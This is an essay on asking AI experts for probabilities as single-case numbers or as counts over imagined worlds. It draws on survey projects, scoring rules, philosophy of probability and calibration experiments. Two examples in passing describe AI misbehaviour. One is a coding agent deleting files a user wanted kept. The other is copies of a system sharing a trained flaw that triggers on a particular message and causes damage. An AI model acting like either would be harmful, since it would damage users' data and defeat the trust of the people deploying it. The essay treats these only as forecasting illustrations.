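# Asking AI experts for frequencies or for single-case probabilities

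## What are the two ways of asking, and what would make one better?

Expert elicitation is the practice of asking informed people for a judgment, usually a number, where nobody has data that would settle the question. Researchers lean on it for artificial intelligence (AI) because the outcomes that people most want to know about, such as human extinction or the automation of all work, have not happened and have left no record to count. The wording of the request matters. Since the 1980s psychologists have found that people often give one answer when they must state the probability of a single event and a different one when they must say how many cases out of a hundred will turn out that way. Take one AI outcome in both forms:

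| Single-case question | Frequency question |
|---|---|
| What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction, or a comparably lasting loss of human power? | Imagine 1,000 worlds like ours. In how many of them do future AI advances cause human extinction, or a comparably lasting loss of human power? |

In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers the left-hand question, with a slightly different ending, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In a single-case question, the expert gives the probability of one particular event. In a frequency question, the expert says how many cases out of a stated number will have the outcome. When those cases are imagined worlds, as here, it is called a hypothetical-world question. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned AI experts to the two forms, so we have to judge which is better from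 evidence about other people and other questions, plus some arithmetic.

Three large projects collect forecasts about AI from experts, mostly in the single-case form. AI Impacts, a research organisation, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which surveys people who have published at leading AI venues. In the 2023 round, 2,778 people took part, about 15% of those contacted. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. Its 169 participants were a mix of specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological risk and superforecasters, people whose forecasts had been highly accurate in earlier tournaments. Since June 2025 the same institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of more than 300 experts, with 60 superforecasters and some 1,400 members of the public for comparison. The institute's *Forecasting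 Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth round, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

### Why the two answers should match

Suppose an expert thinks an outcome has probability *p* in each of *N* worlds. Each world adds *p* to the expected number of worlds with the outcome, so that number is *N* × *p*, even if the worlds are not independent. An expert who says 5% should therefore answer 50 when asked about 1,000 worlds, and an answer of 50 in effect implies a probability of 5%.

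Experts can miss this figure for innocent reasons, such as rounding. An expert who thinks the probability is 0.3% but must give a whole number out of 100 has to choose between 0, which denies the risk, and 1, which more than triples it. If the question asks about 1,000 worlds instead, the expert can answer 3.

Multiplying the number of worlds by the probability (*N* × *p*) gives an average, and people may report something else. An expert might think there is an 80% chance that the whole danger is illusory, and a 20% chance that it is real and would strike a quarter of all worlds like ours. That comes to a probability of 5%, or an average of 50 worlds in 1,000. But if the danger is either real in all 1,000 worlds or illusory in all of them (which depends on what "like ours" holds fixed), the count would be either 0 or roughly 250, and 0 is much more likely. An expert who takes "in how many?"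 to mean "what is the most likely number?" will correctly write 0. A researcher can avoid this by asking for the average number, although few people outside statistics would find that question natural.

Once the researcher has dealt with both, a systematic difference between the forms needs explaining. If experts are assigned at random to two groups, and the group asked for frequencies gives consistently lower figures, then the wording lowered them, since nothing else separates the groups. This doesn't show which group is nearer the truth. Treating the lower figure as the sober one, or the frequency answer as the considered one, needs a separate argument.

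### Three things that change together

The two questions about AI and extinction differ in more than the thing the expert counts. The first invites a percentage and the second a whole number out of 1,000. A researcher can vary the thing counted and the response scale (the form in which the expert must give the number) separately:

| | Percentage scale | Count or odds scale |
|---|---|---|
| One event | What is the probability, in per cent, that AI causes human extinction? | Complete the sentence: "There is a 1 in ___ chance that AI causes human extinction." |
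| Many worlds | In what percentage of worlds like ours does AI cause human extinction? | In how many of 1,000 worlds like ours does AI cause human extinction? |

If an experiment compares only the top left cell with the bottom right one and finds a difference, we can't tell whether it came from picturing many worlds or from writing down a whole number. Testing the other two cells would settle that, but many experiments leave them out.

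Examples shown beside the question are a third factor, and they can be added to any of the four cells. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described how much they may matter. The institute had asked several hundred members of the public for the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. It then showed the same people a short list of rare events with their true probabilities, such as death by lightning, and asked them to answer again on a 1-in-X scale. The median answer dropped by a factor of about 600,000.

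This result is not evidence about frequency questions, though people sometimes treat it that way, because respondents judged one event both times. The scale and the examples changed together, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. Karger did have some evidence that the examples had an effect of their own. When the institute cut the lowest ones from the list, it found that several respondents had simply been picking the lowest figure on offer. They may have been badly calibrated, or they may have picked the lowest number to convey "very unlikely". As of 2024 the institute had not tried the procedure on superforecasters or specialists.

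People can also disagree about what a percentage is counting. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each of three scenarios as the closest match to reality. The average answer for the "rapid progress" scenario was 23%, and the institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the text after readers objected. A panelist could be almost certain that rapid progress will not happen and still expect 23% of colleagues to pick that scenario in 2030.

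### What "better" could mean

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 20% chance and two of them happen, the forecaster is calibrated on that set. Calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. In a town where it rains one day in five, a forecaster who says "20%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

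The Brier score captures more. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For the ten events above, the two that happened each contribute (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the eight that did not each contribute (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, for a total of 1.6 and an average of 0.16. A second forecaster who gave 80% to the two events that happened and 5% to the other eight would score 0.01. A forecaster who gave 50% to every event would score 0.25.

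The Brier score barely penalizes large relative errors about rare events. Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, and one expert says 2% while another says 0.1%. The first expert's estimate is twenty times too high, but on average their score is worse by only (0.02 − 0.001)², or about 0.0004. That error may matter enormously to a policymaker deciding how much to spend on prevention. Calibration separates the two experts more clearly, but only with many cases. Among 200 comparable events, the first expert's figure implies about four occurrences and the second's most likely none. Many of the probabilities that people want from AI experts are, or may be, this low.

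Spread is how far apart experts' answers lie. Five experts who say 4%, 5%, 5%, 6% and 7% have a small spread, and five who say 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30% have a large one, although the middle answer is 5% in both groups. When probabilities are small, the conclusion can depend on whether spread is measured by differences or ratios. In the conversation with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger gave the example of the XPT forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100. AI specialists began at a median of 6% and superforecasters at 0.5%. After months of argument, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had shrunk by more than half in percentage points, but the ratio had only fallen from 12 to about 8, which Karger was inclined to count as hardly any convergence.

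A smaller spread in experts' answers also counts in favour of a format only if there is some reason to think the variation it removed was noise, for instance because the same expert gives different answers to the same question a week apart. Experts who all copy the same published estimate agree perfectly. Similarly, if the frequency format draws everyone towards a few convenient counts, such as 1 or 10 out of 100, their answers will be closer together even though nobody has learned anything.

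Coherent answers obey the rules of probability, for example that a narrower event is never more probable than a broader one containing it. In LEAP's ninth round, the institute asked for the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years, once for catastrophes from any cause and once for those caused by AI. An expert who answers 10% for any cause and 20% for AI has given contradictory answers. The institute computed the ratio of each respondent's AI probability to their any-cause probability, and any ratio above 1 is a contradiction. This has to be checked person by person, because a group's medians can look coherent even when some of its members' answers are not.

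Incoherence has a cost in accuracy that does not depend on what happens. Let the expert with 20% and 10% replace both figures with 15%, and add up the squared errors on the two questions:

| What happens | Errors with 20% and 10% | Errors with 15% and 15% |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| An AI catastrophe | 1.450 | 1.445 |
| A catastrophe from another cause only | 0.850 | 0.745 |

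The revised answers do better in every row. Any set of answers that breaks the rules of probability can be improved in this way, so a format that makes experts more coherent removes one kind of avoidable error before any outcome is known. More coherent experts aren't necessarily accurate, though. Someone who gives extinction a 90% chance by 2050 and a 95% chance by 2100 is coherent but may be wildly wrong.

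Coherence checks also require respondents to understand one event as nested within the other, which can be hard to establish. Grace and colleagues defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" as the same for every occupation. Since occupations are made up of tasks, full automation should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, or at least not much later. But the year by which respondents thought full automation was 50% likely was about 70 years after the year they gave for high-level machine intelligence. They may have been incoherent, or some may have had two different events in mind, since only the first question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the second followed a series of questions about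 particular jobs. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap.

### What nobody can check yet

A researcher can measure coherence and spread as soon as the answers come in, because both depend only on the answers. Calibration and the Brier score also need outcomes, and for extinction by 2100 those are more than seventy years away. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the field as one "with slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Waiting would not entirely fix this, because if AI does cause extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Extinction forecasts can therefore be scored only if extinction does not happen, in which case a forecast of zero always gets the best score.

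The obvious substitute is to score experts on questions that resolve soon and give more weight on the long-run questions to those who did well. The XPT included short-run questions partly for this purpose. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes by 2025, and the next batch will resolve in 2030. Accuracy on the 38 had almost no correlation with participants' beliefs about long-run risk. A wording that improves short-run AI forecasts would therefore be useful in itself, but nobody can yet say that it would also improve forecasts for 2100. A single dramatic outcome doesn't help much either. The tournament's domain experts gave an 8.6% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so.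 The miss badly hurt their Brier score, but it is compatible with good calibration, since about one in twelve of the events that a calibrated forecaster rates at 8.6% will happen.

To get around the problem, Karger prefers to test question formats on rare events whose frequency is already known. Researchers would ask people how likely a person is to die by lightning, or under a falling fridge, word the question in several ways, and see which wording brings the answers closest to the true figure. This would show which formats people handle well when probabilities are very small, something researchers know surprisingly little about. It is less clear that the results would apply to AI. Lightning kills people every year, so someone thinking of cases can draw on news reports or half-remembered statistics. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential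 risk*, concede that even skilled forecasters are limited in what they can do with "rare or unprecedented events", and a lack of precedent is a different difficulty from rarity. If a frequency question improves the lightning estimates because it prompts people to recall actual deaths, it may not help experts estimate the risk of extinction from AI, because they have no such deaths to recall.

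## What is being counted when an expert imagines a hundred worlds?

Someone who guesses how many people lightning kills each year can be wrong about real deaths. It is harder to say what an expert would be wrong about after answering "50 out of 1,000 worlds", since there is only one world and nobody will ever inspect the other 999. Not every frequency question has this difficulty. "Out of 1,000" can refer to things that exist, to things that have already happened, or to things that the expert makes up on request:

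| What fills the denominator | Example | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems or runs | In how many of 1,000 runs will this coding agent delete files that the user wanted to keep? | Run the agent 1,000 times and count |
| Past cases | Of the species that met a more intelligent competitor, how many died out? | Go through the record, once people agree on the list |
| Imagined worlds | In how many of 1,000 worlds like ours does AI cause human extinction by 2100? | No check exists |

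Counting real runs is ordinary measurement. If an expert predicts 30 failures and 200 occur, the expert was wrong, and a few hundred such predictions are enough to judge the expert's calibration. This kind of question suits AI better than wars or elections, because a developer can rerun the same system under the same conditions as often as money allows.

Counting can also settle disagreements. Suppose two experts each give a failure probability for each of 100,000 runs, and on 5,000 of those runs one says about 30% and the other about 10%. Once someone counts the failures in those 5,000 runs, at least one expert will have to revise. Roth and Tolbert (2025) use this reasoning in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* to show that two predictive models cannot differ widely on a large share of cases and both remain equally well supported by the data, although they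 can if they differ on only a single run.

A count of failures in test runs covers only existing systems, in conditions that somebody tried. A thousand runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, since a system with that rate would get through them all about one time in twenty. If people use the system a million times a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. The runs are even weaker evidence about next year's system, which the developer will train differently, and they can't include human extinction.

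Past cases provide a real record, but somebody has to decide which parts of it resemble AI. Freitas Groff (2023) used comparisons with past cases to get starting estimates of the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, would cause human extinction by 2070. The estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the comparisons used and how they were combined. For AGI taking control of the resources that people now control, the range was 5% to 60%.

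An expert who imagines 1,000 worlds supplies both the cases and the outcomes. If the answer is 50 out of 1,000, no fact about the worlds determined that number, so they add no evidence. Picturing them may still help the expert think better, and experiments can test whether it does.

### Can one event have a probability?

Statisticians debated this question long before AI, and the mathematician Richard von Mises took the strictest position in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, a 1940 lecture. He defined probability only for a "kollektiv", an endless sequence of observations in which the share of each result settles towards a fixed limit. The limit must also be the same for any part of the sequence that a gambler could pick out by a rule using only earlier results. In throws of a die, for example, sixes must have the same limiting share among the chosen throws as among all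 of them. The probability is this limit, and it describes the sequence. Von Mises would not attach a probability to "a single event by itself", and refused to say how probable it is that Napoleon was a historical person rather than a solar myth.

Von Mises applied his frequency view of probability even to life insurance. Yap, writing about how to teach probability, retells an example from von Mises's book *Probability, Statistics and Truth*. In a large group of men who took out insurance before the age of forty, after a medical examination, a fraction of 0.011 died in their forty-first year. On von Mises's account, 0.011 is a property of the group, not the probability that Mr. X, one of its members, will die that year.

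The coding agent in the table would pass this test well enough. Human extinction caused by AI is a case like Napoleon's, and asking about 1,000 worlds doesn't make it pass. Von Mises did allow some idealization. He answered the objection that every real sequence is finite by pointing out that every real line is finite too, and geometers still work with infinite ones. But the infinite sequence of die throws extends a finite sequence that people have observed, and nobody has observed even a short sequence of worlds.

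The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought this was backwards, because people have to judge single events all the time. A manufacturer budgeting for a new factory has to forecast the costs and sales of that one factory. De Finetti (1933) remarks in *On the Probability Concept* that without these forecasts the budget is a useless exercise in arithmetic. On this view, a probability is somebody's degree of belief and doesn't require a sequence of repeated events.

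De Finetti also argued that the frequency definition fails on its own terms. Changing the first thousand or billion results of an infinite sequence doesn't change its limit, but those are the only results anyone will live to see. If infant mortality keeps falling towards zero for ever, the limiting frequency of infant deaths is zero, yet an insurer who priced this year's risk at zero would go bankrupt. A defender of the definition might restrict the sequence to children born in a single year, but there are only finitely many of those, so the defender has to add "an infinity of other imaginary born people". These imaginary children must live or die in the right proportions to give the correct limit. For de Finetti, choosing those proportions relies on the intuitive notion of probability that the frequency definition was supposed to replace.

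The 999 other worlds are imaginary newborns of this kind. An expert can't look at them to find out that 50 end in extinction, so the expert must first have some opinion about how likely extinction is, and then choose the number of extinctions to match. The two men disagreed about nearly everything here, but both would deny that the imagined worlds add information. They would disagree about whether the expert's 5% was a legitimate number to begin with.

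If probability is only belief, de Finetti still owed an explanation of why observed frequencies should matter to it. The explanation, which English readers can find in de Finetti's *Foresight* (1992), a translation of an essay from the 1930s, is exchangeability. A person treats a series of events as exchangeable when only the number of occurrences matters to them and the order does not. Someone who finds "failure, success, success" exactly as probable as "success, success, failure", and likewise for every longer series, holds exchangeable beliefs. De Finetti proved that such beliefs about an endless series of yes-or-no events have a particular form, which Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, describes as a mixture of independent coin-tossing experiments. The person reasons as if somebody were tossing a coin of unknown bias θ, and has an opinion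 about θ. Their probability of *k* occurrences in *n* trials is then the average of

C(*n*, *k*) × θ^*k* × (1 − θ)^(*n* − *k*)

over that opinion, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*. Each observed trial shifts the opinion about θ, and through it the probability for the next trial. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti*, credits this result with closing the gap between frequency and degree of belief, and so with making the subjective view usable for statisticians.

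### When the worlds share a fact

The theorem also shows what an expert commits to by giving a count of worlds. Suppose an expert thinks controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and puts the probability of disaster at 40% if it is hard and 2% if it is easy. The expert's overall probability of disaster is therefore 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2% = 21%. How many of 100 worlds like ours end in disaster?

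If a separate fair coin toss determines whether control is hard or easy in each world, then each world has an independent 21% chance. The count will be about 21, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of √(100 × 0.21 × 0.79), or about 4.

If control is equally hard in all 100 worlds, there was only one coin toss. The count is then either near 40 or near 2. The average is still 21, but the two possibilities each lie 19 away from it, and the ordinary scatter around 40 and around 2 adds a little more:

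| | The worlds differ on how hard control is | The worlds share it |
|---|---|---|
| Average count | 21 | 21 |
| Standard deviation | 4.1 | 19.3 |
| Chance that the count is between 15 and 27 | about 89% | about 0.2% |

So in the second case, the expert's best average is 21, but the expert is nearly certain that the count will not be 21. Asking about more worlds doesn't help. With 1,000 worlds, the standard deviation of the count is about 13 if the worlds differ and about 190 if they share the fact.

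Which of the two cases applies depends on what "like ours" holds fixed, and the usual wording doesn't specify that. The difficulty of controlling AI seems to be mostly a shared fact, since it presumably depends on mathematics and on how learning systems work, and neither would be different if another party had won an election. Other relevant factors, such as which company develops advanced AI first or whether an early accident frightens governments, could easily differ from world to world. An expert who takes the question literally should thus have two possible frequencies in mind, one if control is hard and one if it is easy, but can write down only one number.

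Experts who report the average of the counts they think possible will match their single-case probability. Those who report the median, or middle value, can end up far from it, and a tiny change of mind can shift their answer sharply. For example, if the expert's probability that control is hard falls from 51% to 49%, the probability of disaster barely moves, from 21.4% to 20.6%, but the median count out of 100 drops from 30 to 5.

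Real systems can also share facts. Suppose a company puts 100 copies of one AI system to work, and an engineer thinks it equally likely that training did or did not leave a certain flaw in it. A copy with the flaw has a 40% chance of doing serious damage within a year, and a copy without it has a 2% chance. The copies share the same training, so either all of them have the flaw or none do, and the engineer should expect about 40 damaging copies or about 2. If the company had instead bought 100 systems from 100 developers who worked independently, each with its own even chance of such a flaw, it could plan for about 21. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the company with the copies needs reserves for 40. It may need reserves for all 100 if the flaw shows only when a copy reads a particular message, because the copies could all receive that message on the same morning and fail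 together.

Unlike the expert imagining a hundred worlds, the engineer can watch one copy and learn about the rest. If the first copy does damage, the flaw is almost certainly there, and the probability for the next copy rises from 21% to 38%. With the 100 separate developers, it would stay at 21%. If ten copies run for a year without damage, the chance of the flaw falls from 50% to under 1%, and the estimate for the eleventh copy falls to 2.3%. This inference works only if the engineer can regard the ten trial copies and the rest as exchangeable. If the trial leaves out the conditions that trigger the flaw, ten clean copies are weak evidence that the flaw is absent.

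### Which cases are like this one?

Unlike copies of one system, which are alike almost by construction, past cases are never alike. Von Mises noticed that the same fact can belong to several kollektivs, the sequences of cases over which he defined probability, and so get several probabilities. This didn't bother him, since each probability describes its own sequence, but it is a problem for anyone who needs one number to act on. Philosophers call it the reference class problem.

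Roth and Tolbert illustrate it with an old puzzle about a rodeo. Of 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Ten of the crowd were boy scouts, and 9 of those paid. Three were Canadians, and 2 of those paid. How likely is it that Alfred, the only Canadian scout there, paid? The crowd as a whole suggests 1%, the Canadians 67% and the scouts 90%, and there are no other Canadian scouts to look at. (Read strictly, the figures give Alfred away. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers where only ten people paid, so somebody must be both, and only Alfred is. With twelve payers in the crowd the puzzle works as intended.)

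Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem arises under every interpretation of probability that gives useful guidance, including the subjective one, though people usually treat it as an objection to the frequency view alone. A subjectivist like de Finetti can avoid the problem by allowing any coherent opinion, but then can't explain why anyone should act on such opinions. A subjectivist who agrees that beliefs should respect known frequencies has to say which frequencies. Asking an expert about "worlds like ours" leaves the same choice open, because the expert still has to decide whether our situation resembles that of a species meeting a smarter competitor, a country going through an industrial revolution, or a firm introducing new software.

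Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the reference class problem has no acceptable solution for human extinction caused by AI. They accept that no event has a uniquely correct reference class, and they call the difference between extinction and other events one "of degree, not kind". Past tosses are an excellent guide to a coin toss. An insurer's estimate for car accidents might shift by 20% with the choice of data, which insurers can tolerate. A country leaving the euro is harder, though one can still compare it with other failed negotiations or treaty withdrawals. Extinction from AI is much harder still. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build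 a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

Without a reference class, a forecaster could still reason from a theory, as with asteroids. Nobody has recorded an impact that ended a civilization, but astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and data from nuclear tests help to estimate how much dust it takes to ruin agriculture. No comparable theory connects anything measurable about AI to the loss of control, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgment. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

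Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't choose among these forecasters by their track records. In their thought experiment, forecaster F always states the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, and so badly overstates every very small risk. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than G, and conclude that nobody could ever detect G's habit.

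The trillion comes largely from their assumption that F and G forecast different events, so that luck in the events outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels, and by a rough calculation about 80,000 questions are enough. Only about 800 of those matter, the ones whose true probability is below 1%, because F and G agree on all the others. That is still a lot of rare-event questions (the whole XPT had 172 questions of every kind), but a determined researcher could collect them. So it is possible to find out who exaggerates small risks in general, but that wouldn't show that the same person exaggerates this one. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the same point about forecasts of AGI, which they treat as a one-time event, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization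 RAND.

Unlike von Mises, Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that one can assign probabilities to unique events, and they don't object to forecasts of extinction as an academic exercise. But they think these particular forecasts are too poorly grounded for a government to use them to justify costly restrictions.

In one reply, Freitas Groff draws the opposite lesson from the comparisons, that they give a reason to worry about AI that does not depend on speculation, though most of them do not support odds of doom above one half. Both claims seem right, but a government would mostly want to know whether the risk is closer to 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 6, so this reply concedes a good deal.

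A better reply is that the critics' own claims are uncertain too. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. As a reader objected beneath the essay, this is itself a claim about how likely an unprecedented event is, and it has no better reference class than the forecasts it is meant to replace. Leaving out the number doesn't help either, because one official may use "negligible" for one chance in a million and another for one in a hundred, and neither will notice that they disagree. I think this shows that nobody deciding about AI can avoid judgments of this kind, and that stating them as numbers makes them easier to criticize, but it doesn't show that the numbers are any good.

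Another reader raised a difficulty that applies to imagined worlds. An asteroid's chance of causing extinction depends on whether people try to deflect it, but forecasters can estimate the risk with no attempt at deflection, because asteroids come whether or not people do anything. AI has no such baseline. If people do nothing there is no AI, and the companies that build it also work on making it controllable, because customers want products that do what they are told. An expert who pictures 1,000 worlds therefore has to decide how hard people in those worlds try to prevent the disaster. Two experts who agree about the technology can give very different counts because one pictures alarmed governments and the other complacent ones. The single-case question doesn't specify people's efforts either, but the expert can at least take it to mean whatever people in this world will actually do.

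### Counting panelists instead of worlds

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have experts forecast AI milestones, which happen often enough to build a track record. But they warn that the outcome must be unambiguous, and the interesting milestones rarely are. The Forecasting Research Institute faced this problem with the LEAP question whose average answer, 23%, it first reported as the probability of rapid progress. People might disagree in 2030 about whether slow, moderate or rapid progress best described what had happened. The institute therefore let a future vote of the panel decide, so the outcome is a count of panelists' votes.

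Critics pointed out that the institute had conflated three quantities: the probability that progress will be rapid, the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of panelists who will choose it. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

Even a panelist who thinks clearly will give three different numbers. Suppose the panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects the panel to recognize it 90% of the time if it happens and to wrongly announce it 20% of the time if it doesn't. Then the probability that the panel settles on "rapid" is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

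The share of votes is like the hundred worlds that have a fact in common, because all the panelists will be looking at the same AI progress. One critic imagined a panel of 57 people, of whom 49 would choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 would if it isn't. In this example, a panelist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should expect either about 49 votes or about 13, and the best single number to answer with depends on how the institute scores the answers.

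If the scoring rule penalizes squared error, the best answer is the average, 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3 votes, or 37% of the panel. If it penalizes the plain distance between forecast and result, the best answer is 13 votes, because going one vote higher would bring the panelist closer to the truth with probability 23% and further away with probability 77%. (The critic's own figures, 20 votes and 11, don't match these inputs.) Thirteen of 57 votes is 23%, so under the second rule the share would match the probability by coincidence. The institute used squared error. A panelist who believed these numbers and followed the incentive would have written 37%, and readers of the original report would have taken that for the panelist's probability of rapid progress.

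The choice of rule can matter even more. A panelist might be 51% sure of a transformation so dramatic that every colleague would vote "rapid", and otherwise expect no such votes. The right answer is then 51% under squared error and 100% under plain distance. Narayanan and Kapoor make the related observation that standard scoring rules reward forecasters who are unsure of their own probability for reporting the average of the values they consider plausible, although the median may be closer to what people mean by a true belief.

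Working backwards from a published share to a probability is no easier, because it requires knowing what the panelists think of one another. An answer of 23% is compatible with quite different beliefs about AI:

| Expected votes for "rapid" if progress is rapid | Expected votes for "rapid" if it is not | Probability of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
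| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 86% (49 of 57) | 23% (13 of 57) | under 1% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

Staff at the institute defended the design on the grounds that people can score a forecast of a vote but not an opinion about which scenario best fits the world, and LEAP exists partly to find out how accurate its experts are. They also trust the panel's collective judgment in 2030 more than any one member's. Even if a panelist will call progress rapid whatever happens, they argued, it is still useful to learn how that person expects everyone else to vote. They thought the effect on the report was small, since this was one of 18 questions and several pieces of evidence supported each of the main findings.

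The first point is good, and it is the reason to ask about real people. The question about the stubborn panelist is less convincing, because one number can't separate what panelists think about AI from what they think about the panel. Someone who gives rapid progress a 50% chance and trusts colleagues to notice it will answer 50%. Someone who has no view on AI but thinks half the colleagues always vote for the most exciting option will also answer 50%.

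Some panelists may also have misunderstood the question. It ran to three and a half pages, nearly all of it describing the scenarios, and did not repeat at the end what the panelist was supposed to estimate. One panelist, a superforecaster, said afterwards that he had misread it. The institute had already dropped another question from its analysis because too many people misinterpreted it. Shares of votes and probabilities are both written as percentages, and the institute's own researchers described a share of votes as a probability, so some panelists presumably answered as though it were one.

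The institute corrected its description within weeks, but the probability can't be recovered from the panelists' answers. If most panelists misread the question in the same way, the original sentence may have been close to what they believed, but the answers don't show whether they did. The critics suggested asking for the probability and the vote separately, which would have added a line or two to a question already three and a half pages long.

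## Do frequency questions make judgments better calibrated?

The critics of the LEAP question wanted panelists to give two numbers, a probability and an expected share of the votes. Psychologists made much the same comparison more than thirty years ago with quiz questions, where they could check both numbers against the truth. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz 350 questions with two possible answers each. Students marked their confidence in each answer, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. After every 50 questions, they also estimated how many of those 50 they had answered correctly. Confidence in one answer is a single-case probability, while the estimate for each set of 50 is a frequency of real cases that the researchers could count.

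Fifty of the questions were the usual kind of general-knowledge question, such as whether the zipper was invented before or after 1920. The students' confidence averaged 66.7%, but only 52.9% of their answers were right, so they were overconfident by nearly 14 percentage points. Yet when they estimated how many of the 50 they had got right, their estimates were on average only about one too low. Gigerenzer and colleagues also tried two standard remedies for overconfidence. Warning students about it made no difference, and promising a prize for the best performance made some of them more confident.

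### Why people give two different answers

Gigerenzer and colleagues think that people draw on different memories to answer the two questions. Someone who doesn't know whether Bonn or Heidelberg has more inhabitants looks for a clue in what they know about German cities, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. In pairs of West German cities with more than 100,000 people where only one had such a team, that city was larger 91% of the time. A person who has absorbed this from experience will pick the city with the team and feel about 91% sure. The reference class here is German cities.

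People estimate how many of 50 answers are right by recalling how they usually did on earlier quizzes, not by using clues such as football, so the reference class is sets of quiz questions. Quiz writers like questions that people often get wrong, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north (almost everyone wrongly picks New York). A clue that gives the right answer for 91% of all city pairs will therefore work less often for the pairs a quiz writer chooses. People are then too confident in their single answers, but their estimate of the total is about right because they have learned it from quizzes of this sort.

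If this is correct, overconfidence should disappear when nobody picks the questions for difficulty, and the estimated totals should be too low. The researchers tested this with the other 300 questions. They drew 25 of the 65 large West German cities at random and asked which city was bigger in every possible pair.

| | Answers that were right | Average confidence | Estimated share right |
|---|---|---|---|
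| General-knowledge questions | 52.9% | 66.7% | about 51% |
| Random pairs of cities | 71.7% | 70.8% | about 53% |

On the random pairs, the students' confidence matched their accuracy almost perfectly on average, but their estimates of how many answers they got right were about nine too low out of 50. Of the 80 students, 71 underestimated their totals. One student got between 32 and 40 right in each of the six blocks of 50 but never estimated more than 30.

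The estimates in the last column of the table hardly change. Both times, the students thought they had got slightly more than half right, which is roughly what they would have scored by tossing a coin. That happened to be accurate for the general-knowledge questions. But a tendency to guess about half can't be the whole explanation, because in a second experiment, with 97 new students, the estimates rose with the scores, from 52% on the general-knowledge questions to 63.5% on the city pairs. The scores rose by more, from 56% to 75%.

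So frequency judgments were better calibrated on one set and worse on the other. Gigerenzer and colleagues say their theory does not imply that frequency judgments are better calibrated in general, since these can go wrong for the same reason that confidence does. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) made the stronger claim that researchers can make apparently stable errors like overconfidence disappear by distinguishing single cases from frequencies.

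Part of that argument rests on a view of probability like von Mises's. If probabilities belong only to long sequences, then feeling 70% sure of single answers and getting 53% of them right is not an error, because the two numbers describe different things. In their second experiment, however, Gigerenzer and colleagues told the students that X% of the answers they marked as X% likely should be right, and the students were still overconfident on the general-knowledge questions. A gap between confidence and accuracy also matters to the people who use the numbers. A lawyer who calls victory 99% certain and wins only three-quarters of such cases has misled the clients, whether or not von Mises's view is right.

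The students seem to have known about this problem. At the end of the second experiment, they estimated what share of their answers at each confidence level was right, and 67 of the 97 gave a figure below 100% for the answers they had marked as certain. In interviews, most explained that they had been certain each time. They also knew that some of those answers would be wrong, but not which ones, so they had no particular answer to correct.

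The gap between the two measures also shrank when students judged fewer answers at a time. On the general-knowledge questions, average confidence was about 19 points above the estimated share of right answers when they judged 50 answers, but only about 7 points above it when they judged two. Gigerenzer and colleagues think this is because people can remember how sure they felt about two answers and base their estimate on that. If so, people's frequency estimates differ from their single-case confidence only when they have something else to base them on.

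### An accurate total can hide inaccurate parts

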